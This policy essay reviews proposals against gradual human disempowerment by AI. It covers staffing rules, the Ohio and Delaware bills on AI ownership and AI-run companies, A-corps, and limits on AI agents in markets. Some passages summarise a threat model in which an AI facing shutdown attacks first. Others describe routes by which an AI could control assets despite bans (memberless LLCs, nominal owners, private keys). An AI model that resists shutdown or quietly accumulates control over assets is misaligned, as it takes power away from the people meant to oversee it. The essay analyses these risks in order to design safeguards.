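A requirement for human participation should cover the staff who carry out orders as well as their commanders, because a government can easily replace a few commanders.

Another reply to the objection is that participation preserves human skills. This argument suits electricity grids, air traffic control and hospitals, where an AI failure could be deadly and skills take years to acquire. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people will stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, so the experts could disappear before the machines are ready. Guaranteed posts would give students a reason to train. The number of posts can be small. If a grid operator needs 100 people able to run the network by hand, and a career lasts 25 years, it has to recruit about four a year.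 They would need regular shifts running the network by hand, and their employer's need for a backup would give them some leverage. This argument is weaker for trucking, because people can learn to drive a truck in weeks or months.

Truck drivers have a good case for time to adjust. If 5 per cent of them retire or change jobs each year and nobody replaces them, their number falls from 400,000 to about 240,000 in ten years without any dismissals. Working drivers also fund a union that can oppose automation. Labour groups tied to the Teamsters and the union federation AFL-CIO blocked proposals favourable to autonomous vehicles in at least eight states in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). That influence will shrink along with the number of drivers, so this argument supports a temporary rule. A temporary rule would make little sense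 for judges, whose usefulness as a check on government doesn't end after ten years.

### AI that complements people

Participation would need less protection if people remained worth employing. If someone working with good tools added $50,000 a year to what AI could do alone, a job paying $60,000 would need a subsidy of only $10,000. Collins lists a related earlier argument, Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022), which warned that building human-like AI encourages replacing workers and weakens their bargaining power.

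*Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Douglas, 2025), a post by one of the disempowerment paper's two lead authors, calls for more work on AI that complements people. It suggests benchmarks that score a human and an AI system as a team, and interfaces like the programming tool Cursor for other kinds of work. Douglas admits that this is difficult, because training a model to ask questions when appropriate is harder than training it to trick users into thinking it did what they wanted, and tests with real users are expensive.

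A commenter asked why this would help if full automation followed soon afterwards. Douglas agreed that full automation probably would follow soon by default, but thought the period in which a human with AI outperforms AI alone was worth extending because it was especially valuable for getting useful things done. Douglas also suspected that developers were building general agents because they were an easy target, and that better alternatives might draw some investment away from them.

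The commenter replied that the best way to make AI more helpful to people is probably to make it more capable in general, which also brings automation closer. Douglas conceded that complementary AI makes the problem worse in some ways, but still considered it basically necessary for a solution. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, shares the commenter's doubt and points out that companies already have huge incentives to make people more productive with AI. Greenblatt would rather give everyone an AI representative that advances their interests. Someone responding to Greenblatt asked what such a representative could do for a manual worker who had lost their job to robots and had nothing left to bargain with.

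Another reply to Douglas argued that most of AI's value lies in replacing people entirely, and that automating 90 per cent of a job produces almost no value because the rare, difficult cases still require a person. In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, a commenter attributed more than 99 per cent of the value to full automation. Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, argued in the same discussion that the outcome was not fixed, and estimated that about half of the race to build autonomous agents was due to culture and path dependence.

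The 90 per cent claim is plausible for long-distance driving. A truck that drives itself for all but a few minutes of a journey still needs a driver for the whole journey, so the owner saves no wages. The claim is much less plausible for work that people can divide up. If an AI system drafts nine out of ten of a lawyer's letters, the lawyer saves the time those nine would have taken, and the firm can employ fewer lawyers long before it can do without lawyers entirely.

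This difference affects when to pass a staffing rule. In trucking, the rule costs almost nothing while the technology still needs a driver, so companies have little reason to oppose it. Once the technology no longer needs one, the rule adds a full wage and may halve the truck's running time, which gives companies a strong reason to oppose it. In a law firm, the cost builds up gradually, and a rule requiring only one human lawyer would not stop the firm from replacing nearly all the others.

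## Barring AI systems from owning assets

Staffing rules protect the influence people have as workers. People also have influence as owners, which they could keep even if AI did all the work, provided they remained the owners. The paper therefore proposes restricting AI systems from owning assets. An AI system that kept its earnings could reinvest nearly all of them, whereas people spend much of theirs on living. Suppose AI systems held 1 per cent of all wealth and, without breaking any law or deceiving anyone, increased their holdings by 10 per cent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent. They would hold half of all wealth after about 70 years.

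### What ownership requires in law

Owning something means having rights, which courts will enforce, to use it, keep others away from it, collect the income and sell it. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity such as a company, can hold these rights. Legal personhood doesn't require a mind. Law professor Michael Froomkin explains in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that the law treats corporations as persons because doing so "advances social goals". A legislature could likewise make AI systems legal persons without deciding whether they are conscious.

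AI systems are currently treated as property. If someone left a house to a chatbot, the gift would fail, much as a gift to a dog would, and the house would go to the person's other heirs. Money made by an AI trading system belongs to whoever owns the account. A ban on AI systems owning assets would therefore mostly restate existing law. It would stop courts and agencies from changing that law on their own, but a later legislature could repeal it.

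### Laws that deny personhood

Three American states have passed such laws. Idaho's 2022 law provides that AI, environmental elements, animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". In 2023, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for eleven categories, including AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather.

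Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. As of June, bills were also pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, was challenging Utah's law in court.

The sponsors were mostly concerned with issues other than who will own the economy. Oklahoma's Cody Maynard said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and wanted to stop companies from blaming their accidents on it. Washington's bill followed a local vote to give legal rights to a river, and it listed AI alongside other things, including astronomical objects.

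None of these laws has an expiry date. Tony Rost, who wrote the article in The Regulatory Review, would prefer a ten-year limit because the science of AI consciousness is unsettled. For a rule about power, the more important effect of such a limit is that supporters of the ban would have to win a vote every ten years to keep it, whereas now its opponents have to win one vote to end it.

A law that only denies AI systems personhood leaves a large gap, because an AI system can control assets without being granted any legal status. If an AI system runs a company that owns 10,000 flats, the landlord is the company, which is a legal person in all of these states.

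### Ohio's attempt to forbid control

Ohio's House Bill 469 comes closest to the ban that Drago and Laine proposed in their essays on the intelligence curse. It would deny AI systems personhood and, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), bar them from being an officer, director or manager of a company, or the "owner, controller, or title holder" of any property. Any asset associated with an AI system would belong to the person responsible for the system's "development, deployment, or operation".

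An AI system's developer, deployer and operator may be three different parties. Suppose a laboratory in California develops a trading system, a fund in Columbus deploys it, and a contractor operates it. If the system earns $3 million in an account that nobody has claimed, each of them could argue for a right to the money, and Strohacker does not say whose claim comes first.

The analysis does not define "controller", which is the more important word. A broad reading would cover any AI system that decides what happens to an asset. Because the bill's definition of AI includes software that solves problems by fixed rules, this reading could outlaw programs that rebalance index funds. "Controller" could also mean someone with the legal power to dispose of property, which adds little to "owner". A court would probably choose this narrower reading to avoid banning ordinary software.

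The rule on company posts is clearer, since it would void any appointment of an AI system to a leadership post. Delaware already requires the directors of its corporations to be human, though not the managers of its limited liability companies. A company could still easily satisfy such a rule by appointing a human director who approves whatever the AI system recommends.

Representative Claggett introduced the bill in September 2025. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for AI rules. If the bill lapses when this legislature ends, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

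### Ways round a ban on title

A company with no human members would let an AI system control property without owning it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how to build one from an LLC. The founder writes an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program's output, then resigns as a member. Some states require a company without members to close within a few months, but two companies could avoid this by owning each other, since each would then have a member, though not a human one.

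According to Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, a 2023 *Science* essay co-written by John Nay argued that the law in several states does not clearly stop an AI system from running a company. Wyoming and Tennessee have deliberately gone some way towards allowing this by recognising companies whose members govern them through software on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger.

A legislature could close this route by requiring an identifiable human at the end of every chain of ownership. Officials would then need to know who the owners are, but many states' LLC laws don't require companies to disclose them, and the federal government currently exempts companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its financial crime agency. A state would also have to decide how to treat companies formed elsewhere. Idaho generally recognises companies formed in Delaware, so a Delaware company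 run by AI could buy land in Idaho without Idaho granting personhood to AI.

A trustee holds title to a trust's property but must use it as the trust deed requires, usually for the benefit of others. An AI system can't be a trustee, but a deed could require a human trustee to follow an AI system's investment decisions. Beneficiaries would normally sue a trustee who wasted their money. But some states allow trusts that serve a purpose and have no human beneficiaries, and these need someone else with a reason to check on the trustee.

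Cryptocurrency doesn't need a legal owner. Whoever has the private key, a long secret number, can move the coins, and an AI system can easily generate a key. A court might rule that the coins belong to the company that deployed the system, but the company couldn't collect them without the key. A government has more power when coins are converted into ordinary money, because exchanges have to identify their customers. An AI system could avoid the exchanges by paying people who accept coins.

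The simplest way around a ban on AI ownership is a nominal owner, who holds the title while an AI system makes the decisions. For example, someone could pay a student $200 a month to own a company and sign the documents the AI system sends. Nobody would have to make a false statement, because the student would own the shares.

Many honest arrangements look similar. A retired teacher has almost no say in what a pension fund buys, and may not be able to name any of its investments. But the fund must act for the teacher's benefit, and the teacher receives the pension. In the student's case, the profits go back into the business to serve aims the student didn't choose and may not know. A law against nominal ownership should therefore take into account who gets the money as well as who makes the decisions. It could treat a person as the real owner only if they can take the income, sell the asset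 and dismiss the AI system without its consent.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

In November 2026, Cawley (2026) reported in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* on a plan in Delaware to let AI run an entire business "with only a single human needed". Delaware is the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Its legislators had asked the state's AI Commission to draft a law, according to Delaware News. The draft bill from June, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

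An AI agent would manage each AIC "without routine human supervision or intervention". The AIC could hold property, make contracts and sue in its own name, for any lawful purpose except banking. It would have exactly one member, the owner, who must keep it adequately funded. The owner would be liable for the AIC's debts only if the AIC was underfunded, or if the owner used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or let it do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.

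AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial lasting 30 months, with each test limited to 24 months. A committee of ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would choose the participants. It could also exempt them from particular state rules if the responsible agency agreed. Each AIC would have to tell its trading partners that it is a temporary test that Delaware doesn't endorse, and the AI agent would have to record every action it took. But the public could not obtain the records that participants submit to the state. In *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, Quinn (2026) identifies this exemption as the big question about transparency.

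The phrase "single human" is not quite accurate. The draft's general rules allow either an individual or a company to own an AIC, but only entities may apply to the sandbox, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. During the trial, every AIC would therefore belong to another company. That company must name a human contact, who needn't own any of the company. The application form must ask for the company's key personnel and their past convictions, but the draft doesn't require it to ask who the owners are. Customers would also have to be entities, so an AIC apparently couldn't sell to individuals. This rules out Quinn's opening example, a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna sets the prices and hires the staff.

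The draft does close some of the routes described above. An AIC that loses its owner must dissolve, and one AIC can't own another. But the draft doesn't stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC, although the committee could refuse the application.

The owner would keep considerable formal power, and could read every record, retrain the agent or dissolve the company at any time, but couldn't take over management permanently. If an AIC lost its agent, the owner would have to run the business and appoint another agent within 30 days. A court could dissolve an AIC that went without one for longer. This is nearly the reverse of requiring human participation. The owner would also have a reason to stay out of management, because the liability shield covers the agent's actions, while other laws could still make the owner liable for their own.

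Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a ban would fail and that autonomous business would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. They add that an entity with its own funds at least gives an injured party something to sue. The point about accountability is reasonable, but both have a stake in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would run the sandbox, and Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the state's partnership with industry. Company taxes and fees bring in about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez described a new type of company as "a huge benefit" to it, according to Spotlight Delaware. Because the state would earn money from each AIC it registers, it isn't well placed to limit their number.

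As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced Delaware's bill to let AI agents run companies, and legislators expected to take it up in 2027. It needs the votes of three-fifths of each house to pass. In October, James Comer, chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents and warned that federal legislation might follow. The law professor Andrew Baker called the bill's protection from liability too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

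### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes going further than Delaware and eventually requiring AI agents that deal with the public to act through companies. It starts from the problem that an AI agent can make many copies of itself, hire other companies' models and disappear, so that after an accident nobody can tell which AI caused it or whom that AI was acting for.

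One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. A public registry would list the owners, and a sale would take effect only once it was recorded there. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and only contracts and payments made with it would count as the A-corp's. The managing AI could give its subordinates narrow permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100, which trading partners could check instantly. Businesses would have to verify the certificate before dealing with an agent, much as banks verify their customers.

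The registry would help enforce almost any limit on AI ownership. Hoel and Aguirre also recommend registration in *The Rights Monster* (November 2026), but they combine it with control by natural persons, whereas an A-corp exists so that AI systems can be in control.

| Rule | Can an AI system hold title itself? | Can an AI system run a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota and Utah | No | The personhood laws don't address it |
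| Ohio's House Bill 469 | No | Not as an officer, director or manager |
| Delaware's draft | No, but the company it manages can | Yes, and an AIC must have an AI manager |
| A-corp | No, but the company it runs can | Yes |

Arbel and colleagues discuss the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment by accumulating a large part of the economy. They reply that without A-corps, the returns from automating human work may well go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. They add that a government could tax A-corps' assets and redistribute the revenue.

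The comparison is fair, but the reply overlooks that A-corps are designed to make AI systems behave through the threat of losing money. That threat works only if an AI system needs the A-corp's money for its goals. If the human owner withdrew all the profit every month, a fine would hurt the owner, and the AI system would have little to lose. The deterrent therefore gets stronger as more of the wealth serves the AI system's aims, but human ownership also becomes more nominal. A legislature can't get the full benefit of A-corps while keeping people in full control of what A-corps own.

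### Whether property rights for AI would make people safer

Two of the three authors, Salib and Goldstein, had already defended economic rights for AI in a 2024 paper. *AI Rights for Human Safety* considers AI systems that have no legal rights and whose goals conflict with people's. Because people can switch such a system off at any time, it has a reason to attack first. People can foresee this, which gives them a reason to act even earlier.

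Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side scores 3 if both leave each other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each scores 1. In game theory, this is called the prisoner's dilemma.

Trade can change the outcome. If each side also gains 1 point a year from ten years of peaceful trade, peace is worth 13 points and a surprise attack is still worth 5. Neither side would then attack an opponent it expected to be peaceful. Each would still attack an opponent it expected to attack, so the two sides also need some trust. But an AI system can trade only if it can keep what it earns and enforce contracts. A promise to pay it is worth nothing if its owner may take the payment back the next day. Salib and Goldstein therefore conclude that giving AI systems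 property and contract rights would protect people.

The argument depends on people having something to sell. If AI systems could produce almost everything more cheaply, trade with people might be worth 0.1 points a year. Peace would then be worth only 4 points, and attacking would again be the better option. An attack would also become less risky as AI systems grew stronger, so economic rights would probably protect people best in an early period when people and AI systems need each other.

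Gradual disempowerment differs from violent conflict with AI because it doesn't require anyone to attack. If an AI system follows its owner's instructions, the two have no conflict for property rights to settle. If AI systems have goals of their own, property rights might keep the peace while trades that benefit both sides raise the AI systems' share of wealth from 1 per cent to half. People who fear violent conflict with AI therefore have a reason to let AI systems own assets, which people who fear gradual disempowerment would forbid. A cap on what each AI system could own might be a compromise, but it would require a way to decide what counts as a single owner.

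### Splitting a business among thinly funded companies

Caps and capital requirements are easy to get around if forming a company costs almost nothing. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses this problem in a paper abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and asks when it leaves anyone with enough reason to be careful.

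For example, suppose a business has $10 million and 100 AI-run repair robots, and one of them causes a fire that does $5 million of damage. If one company owns all the robots, it can pay in full. If each robot belongs to a separate company with $100,000, the victim gets 2 per cent of the loss and the owner keeps the other 99 companies. Even if each company had five robots and $500,000, the victim would get only 10 per cent.

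AI systems also share defects. If all 100 robots run on the same model and one flaw makes each one start a fire, the damage is $500 million, and even the undivided company can pay only 2 per cent of it. The model's developer is best placed to prevent this, but Zucca argues that under current law the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm the model's defects cause. Capital rules borrowed from insurance don't help much, because they typically require enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. Preventing a disaster expected once in 500 years therefore barely reduces the capital a developer must hold.

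Zucca would add up liability across all companies under common control and make developers pay for defects in their models, with capital set aside for the purpose. Ohio's bill, which is weaker, would let a victim pursue the parent company if someone had "intentionally undercapitalized" a subsidiary to avoid paying, but intent is hard to prove. Delaware's draft would set minimum capital for each AIC separately. During the trial, the committee could refuse an applicant that wanted a hundred AICs, but Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move them into ordinary law if the trial succeeds.

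A cap on AI ownership would also be harder to avoid if it counted the combined holdings of companies under common control. But if copies of one model ran 1,000 companies for 1,000 nominal owners, a court would have to decide whether the companies had one controller or 1,000. Treating the copies as one controller would also combine the holdings of 1,000 unconnected shopkeepers who had bought the same AI product.

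### Whether the owners stay in power

Nearly all of these designs make a person or a company the ultimate owner, which is useful only if owning something still gives people power over it. Davidson, who wrote notes on the disempowerment paper, argues that people who own the AI systems will stay in power. Kulveit and Duvenaud reply that people can legally own something without really controlling it.

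Davidson is right only if AI systems do what their owners want and the owners understand enough to know what they want. Courts and police must keep enforcing property rights, even against companies far richer than the state. Owners must also be able to overrule their AI systems without losing their businesses to competitors that never do. Even then, only people who own assets would be protected. The richest tenth of American households hold the large majority of household-owned shares, so people who live on wages could lose nearly all of their influence while the owners kept theirs.

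Kulveit and Duvenaud need to assume more than that owners will delegate control, since owners have always done so. In 1932, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means showed that managers, rather than the scattered shareholders, controlled many of America's largest companies. Shareholders have still collected dividends ever since, which suggests that people can give up daily control for generations without losing their property.

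Other title holders have fared worse than shareholders. The Merovingian kings of the Franks kept their throne for decades after officials called mayors of the palace had begun to run the kingdom. In 751 one of those officials, Pepin, deposed the last of them and became king. The kings had no army to call on except the one the mayors controlled, whereas shareholders could sue their managers, sell the company or vote in a new board, and plenty of other people knew how to run a business.

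The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether an owner can replace the AI system. A person whose $2 million portfolio is managed by one AI system can move it to another, and as long as the systems differ, the threat to leave gives the owner some power. If every provider uses the same underlying model, moving the money may change nothing. If no human still knows how to manage the portfolio, the owner can choose only between AI systems.

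A ban on AI ownership would achieve most of what its supporters want if Davidson is right, and nominal owners would be a minor enforcement problem. But if Kulveit and Duvenaud are right, a ban on formal title protects little unless the law also keeps owners able to take their property back. A legislature that can't tell who is right could require large owners to prove that ability once a year by running a small part of their assets without the AI system, for example 2 per cent for a month. A company with €5 billion in assets would have to run €100 million of them this way. If its directors couldn't find anyone to do it, they would learn that they were nominal owners while they still had the legal power to change that.

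## Restricting AI participation in markets

An AI system can take part in a market without owning anything. When Anthropic first had Claude run a small office shop in 2025, Claude chose the stock, set the prices and sold the goods, using a company's assets. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A law against AI systems owning property would not have changed any of those sales.

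Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output and steers companies toward what people want. Kulveit and colleagues point out that individuals still make most of the decisions behind economic activity, but expect AI to take over more of them, including firms' choice of investments and suppliers. Spending by AI agents still reflects human demand when they buy what their users want, such as a pair of shoes, but not when they buy for purposes no person chose.

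### How the law controls trading software

Share trading offers the most developed model for a restriction, because software has traded shares for decades. The EU counts trading as algorithmic if a program determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, other than the exchange it goes to. According to a non-binding briefing from ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, a trade is algorithmic if the program chose the quantity, even if a trader authorises every order. This definition is harder to evade than the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions, because a firm can't avoid it by having a person approve the orders.

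Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that use algorithmic trading to notify both their home regulator and the regulator of the exchange (*Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*). The home regulator may also demand details of their strategies and limits. In the United States, *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, refers to a requirement that people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms register.

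*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires a firm to test a trading program away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must approve its use. Every year the firm must also check that its systems can handle twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months. ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

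The firm also needs automatic limits that act before an order reaches the exchange. The EU rules require it to block orders that are unusually large or outside a set price range. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must shut off until a designated employee turns it back on. The US market access rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these financial limits, so a customer who trades through the broker's connection can't loosen them.

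If something still goes wrong, an EU firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm remains fully responsible even if it bought the software. In the US, the broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

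### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US rule already applied to Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, when a software error cost it more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, traces the loss to a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that this function used to detect when it had filled an order, and did not retest the function.

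In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of Knight's eight order-sending servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once activated the old function, so when the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran that function without its counter and kept sending orders that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders became more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

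People at Knight had several chances to stop the failure. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff generally didn't review such messages. Senior employees saw large positions building up at the opening and couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers fail in the same way. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting the system.

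Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but nobody had connected the limit to the system that sent orders. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Had they grown steadily, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. An automatic limit could have reacted faster than even an alert, well-trained supervisor, who could not have acted within that second.

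Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). That is less than 3 per cent of what the error cost, so avoiding such losses gives trading firms a much stronger reason than the penalty to want working limits. Firms would have no such incentive to follow a rule that protected the human share of decisions, because breaking it may well make them more money.

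### What the trading rules leave alone

These rules protect the firm, its trading partners and the stability of the market. They don't limit the share of trading that software may do, so a firm can comply with all of them and still automate every trade. ESMA says in its briefing that professional trading without algorithms "can be considered an exception nowadays", and treats this as a reason for clear definitions rather than as a problem in itself.

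One EU rule even requires firms to keep some algorithms trading. A firm that uses algorithms as a market maker, continuously offering both to buy and to sell, must keep doing so for an agreed part of the trading day. Lawmakers worried that other traders would suddenly have nobody to deal with if the algorithms withdrew.

The testing rules also exempt a program that only picks investments, if people then place the orders manually. The exemption makes sense for market stability, because such a program can't flood an exchange with orders. But choosing which companies receive money gives more influence over the economy than choosing the minute at which to buy. A regulator concerned about gradual disempowerment would therefore want to examine the exempt programs first.

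The EU rules require firms to employ enough skilled staff to manage their algorithms, and the person who restarts a disabled system must be an employee. This requires some human participation, but the staff manage the trading system and need not decide what it buys.

### How agents pay and make contracts

Online shopping has no equivalent of the broker, who stands between the trader and the exchange and can block an order. Yet nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a binding contract even if no person has read the terms. The person or company using a program is normally bound by what the program does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

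Payment companies have developed ways to show what a user authorised an agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of a user's instructions. A user who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who will be away signs conditions in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200, and the agent may buy once it can meet them. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced that month, can use a payment token that works only with one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Visa and Mastercard have also built systems that help shops recognise approved agents.

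Payments law fits these mandates imperfectly. The EU's second Payment Services Directive generally requires a payer to authenticate an online payment for a specific amount and a specific recipient. Someone who tells an agent to book any decent hotel under €150 doesn't know the exact price or the hotel when they sign. American law limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic payments, but a bank could argue that a customer who gave an agent their payment details had authorised even its foolish purchases.

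Agents also need a way to identify themselves. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest giving each agent a decentralised identifier, a unique digital name that the agent or its owner controls without a central authority. Others could attach signed credentials to it. For example, a marketplace might certify that a selling agent had completed its past sales. A buyer could then check the signature and decide whether to trust the marketplace.

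For short tasks, they would allow disposable agents whose identifiers need no registration. This is convenient, but an agent with a bad record could return under a new name without penalty. A regulator would need to be able to link the identifier to a person, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity.

The link to a person can break when agents hire other agents. In an example from Arbel and colleagues, a user accepts an offer of faster internet, and a swarm of agents from several companies connects the house to a defence contractor's network, with no clear record of which one approved it. A signed mandate would prevent this confusion only if every agent in the chain had to carry it and could not pass on more authority than it received.

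A valid mandate also does not prevent bad purchases. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "agent traps", websites designed to trick agents into spending money or revealing private information. A spending cap at least limits how much money a tricked agent can lose.

### Separate markets for agents

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents could trade with one another in a partly separate market, which they call a sandbox economy. Its most important feature would be its permeability, meaning how much it and the human economy can affect each other. With full permeability, agents would be taking part in the ordinary economy, and the researchers expect something close to this to emerge by default. A completely sealed market would be useless because nobody could get anything out of it.

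Between these extremes, agents could pay each other in a currency of their own. If two people's agents were trying to book the same hotel room, one could let the other have it in return for some of this currency, then spend it later on something its user cares about more. People could exchange the currency for ordinary money, but only within limits and with some human oversight.

The restrictions are mainly meant to contain crashes. Automated trading is thought to have turned a fall in US share prices into a sudden collapse in the "flash crash" of 2010. Tomašev and colleagues fear that agents negotiating faster than people can follow might cause similar collapses across many markets. They propose that AI overseers watch for trouble, automated systems freeze suspicious accounts or transactions, and human experts decide the hardest cases.

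An exchange limit would contain only part of the damage. Suppose agents' users hold €1 billion in agent currency and can exchange at most €10 million a day. If the currency collapsed, the limit would slow the rush into ordinary money, but the users would still lose their €1 billion. If a city's shops booked all their deliveries through the agent market, the collapse could empty their shelves within days, even if no money crossed the boundary. According to the paper, insulation depends on how much economic activity goes through the separate market, so the separation would weaken as the market became more useful.

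Containing crashes and preserving human influence require different boundaries around AI markets. A nearly sealed market might be very stable while its agents used more and more electricity and computing power to serve one another. To preserve human influence, the boundary should let people send instructions in and get the results back. It should also stop agents from spending what they earn in the market on outside land or energy for purposes nobody gave them.

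Tomašev and colleagues also want to prevent people with better agents from getting better deals, a pattern found in early studies of AI negotiation. They suggest giving every user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources such as computing time. The auction would be fair if no user preferred someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. The currency would give people some purchasing power that did not depend on wages, but only for resources sold in the auction. They acknowledge that more capable agents might still bid more cleverly and that people without agents would need some other arrangement.

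Keeping the market separate would be difficult because no single party controls its permeability. If one hotel accepted ordinary money directly from agents, it would attract customers, and other hotels would have a reason to follow. The paper recommends starting with supervised trials, such as managing a campus electricity grid or a city's delivery vehicles, in which a single authority could set the boundary for everyone.

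### Exclusion, caps and named principals

A legislature could restrict AI in ordinary markets by excluding it, capping its share of the volume, or requiring every AI agent to name a human principal.

| Restriction | What a regulator would have to observe | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Whether a person or a program made each purchase | The agent's savings in money and time |
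| Cap on AI's share | The total volume, and who decided each trade | Some of those savings, plus access once the market reaches the cap |
| Named principal | Whether each agent carries a valid link to a person | Some privacy, and a small cost for checks |

Excluding AI agents from a market does people the least harm where supply is fixed. If 50,000 agents compete for 10,000 concert tickets, they create no extra seats, and people without agents would be better off if all the agents stayed out. The US BOTS Act of 2016 partly excludes them by banning software that gets around limits on ticket purchases. Enforcement has been slow, and the first cases came more than four years after the law passed.

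Excluding AI agents from insurance or electricity markets, where comparing offers saves money, would be expensive. If an agent saved each of 20 million households €300 and ten hours a year, they would lose €6 billion and 200 million hours a year under a ban. Many households would ignore the ban, and shops can't easily detect this because they receive only clicks. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, accusing it of disguising its shopping agent as a person using an ordinary browser. Tomašev and colleagues describe ways to prove that an account belongs to a unique human, such as an iris scan, but these would not prove that the human chose the purchase.

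Of the three restrictions, only a cap would directly preserve a human share of decisions. The EU already caps one kind of "dark" trading, in which traders do not publish their offers beforehand, at 7 per cent of all EU trading in a share. ESMA's *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers* (2025) set out the change from two caps to this one. Such a cap is enforceable because trading venues know which trades used the exemption from publishing offers and can report their volumes.

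A cap on AI trading would be harder to define. If it used the EU's definition of algorithmic trading, professional traders would probably exceed almost any cap immediately. A regulator could instead count only trades where software chose the investment, but an order for 1,000 shares looks the same whether a fund manager or a model chose the company. Officials would have to inspect the fund's internal records, which might show only that a manager had approved the model's choice.

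A cap would also worsen the prices people pay. The economists Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld found in 2011 that algorithmic trading had narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for shares in large American companies. If a cap on such trading raised costs by 0.05 per cent, a pension fund that trades €1 billion of shares a year would pay €500,000 more. In a consumer market, AI agents might reach a 40 per cent cap by noon, and people who relied on them would then have to shop for themselves or wait until the next day. Selling places under the cap would avoid the wait but favour the richest buyers.

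A requirement that agents name a principal would be much easier to enforce. An inspector could set up a test shop and check whether the agents that came to it carried valid credentials. Tomašev and colleagues mention that the law might even ban transactions with unregistered agents. They also describe zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would reduce the loss of privacy by letting an agent show that it has enough money without revealing its user's whole budget.

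However, naming a principal would by itself preserve accountability but no human share of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier scenario in which fully automated companies close deals faster by preferring to trade with each other. Checking a digital credential takes a fraction of a second, so these companies could name a principal for every deal and otherwise carry on as before. The principal might also be one in name only, like the student paid to own a company.

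The register would still be worth having because the other restrictions depend on it. A regulator needs it to distinguish an agent buying groceries for a family from one buying on nobody's behalf; otherwise, a cap would apply to both. With the register, a legislature could leave the family's agent alone and limit how much any one person may authorise agents to buy in a particular market.

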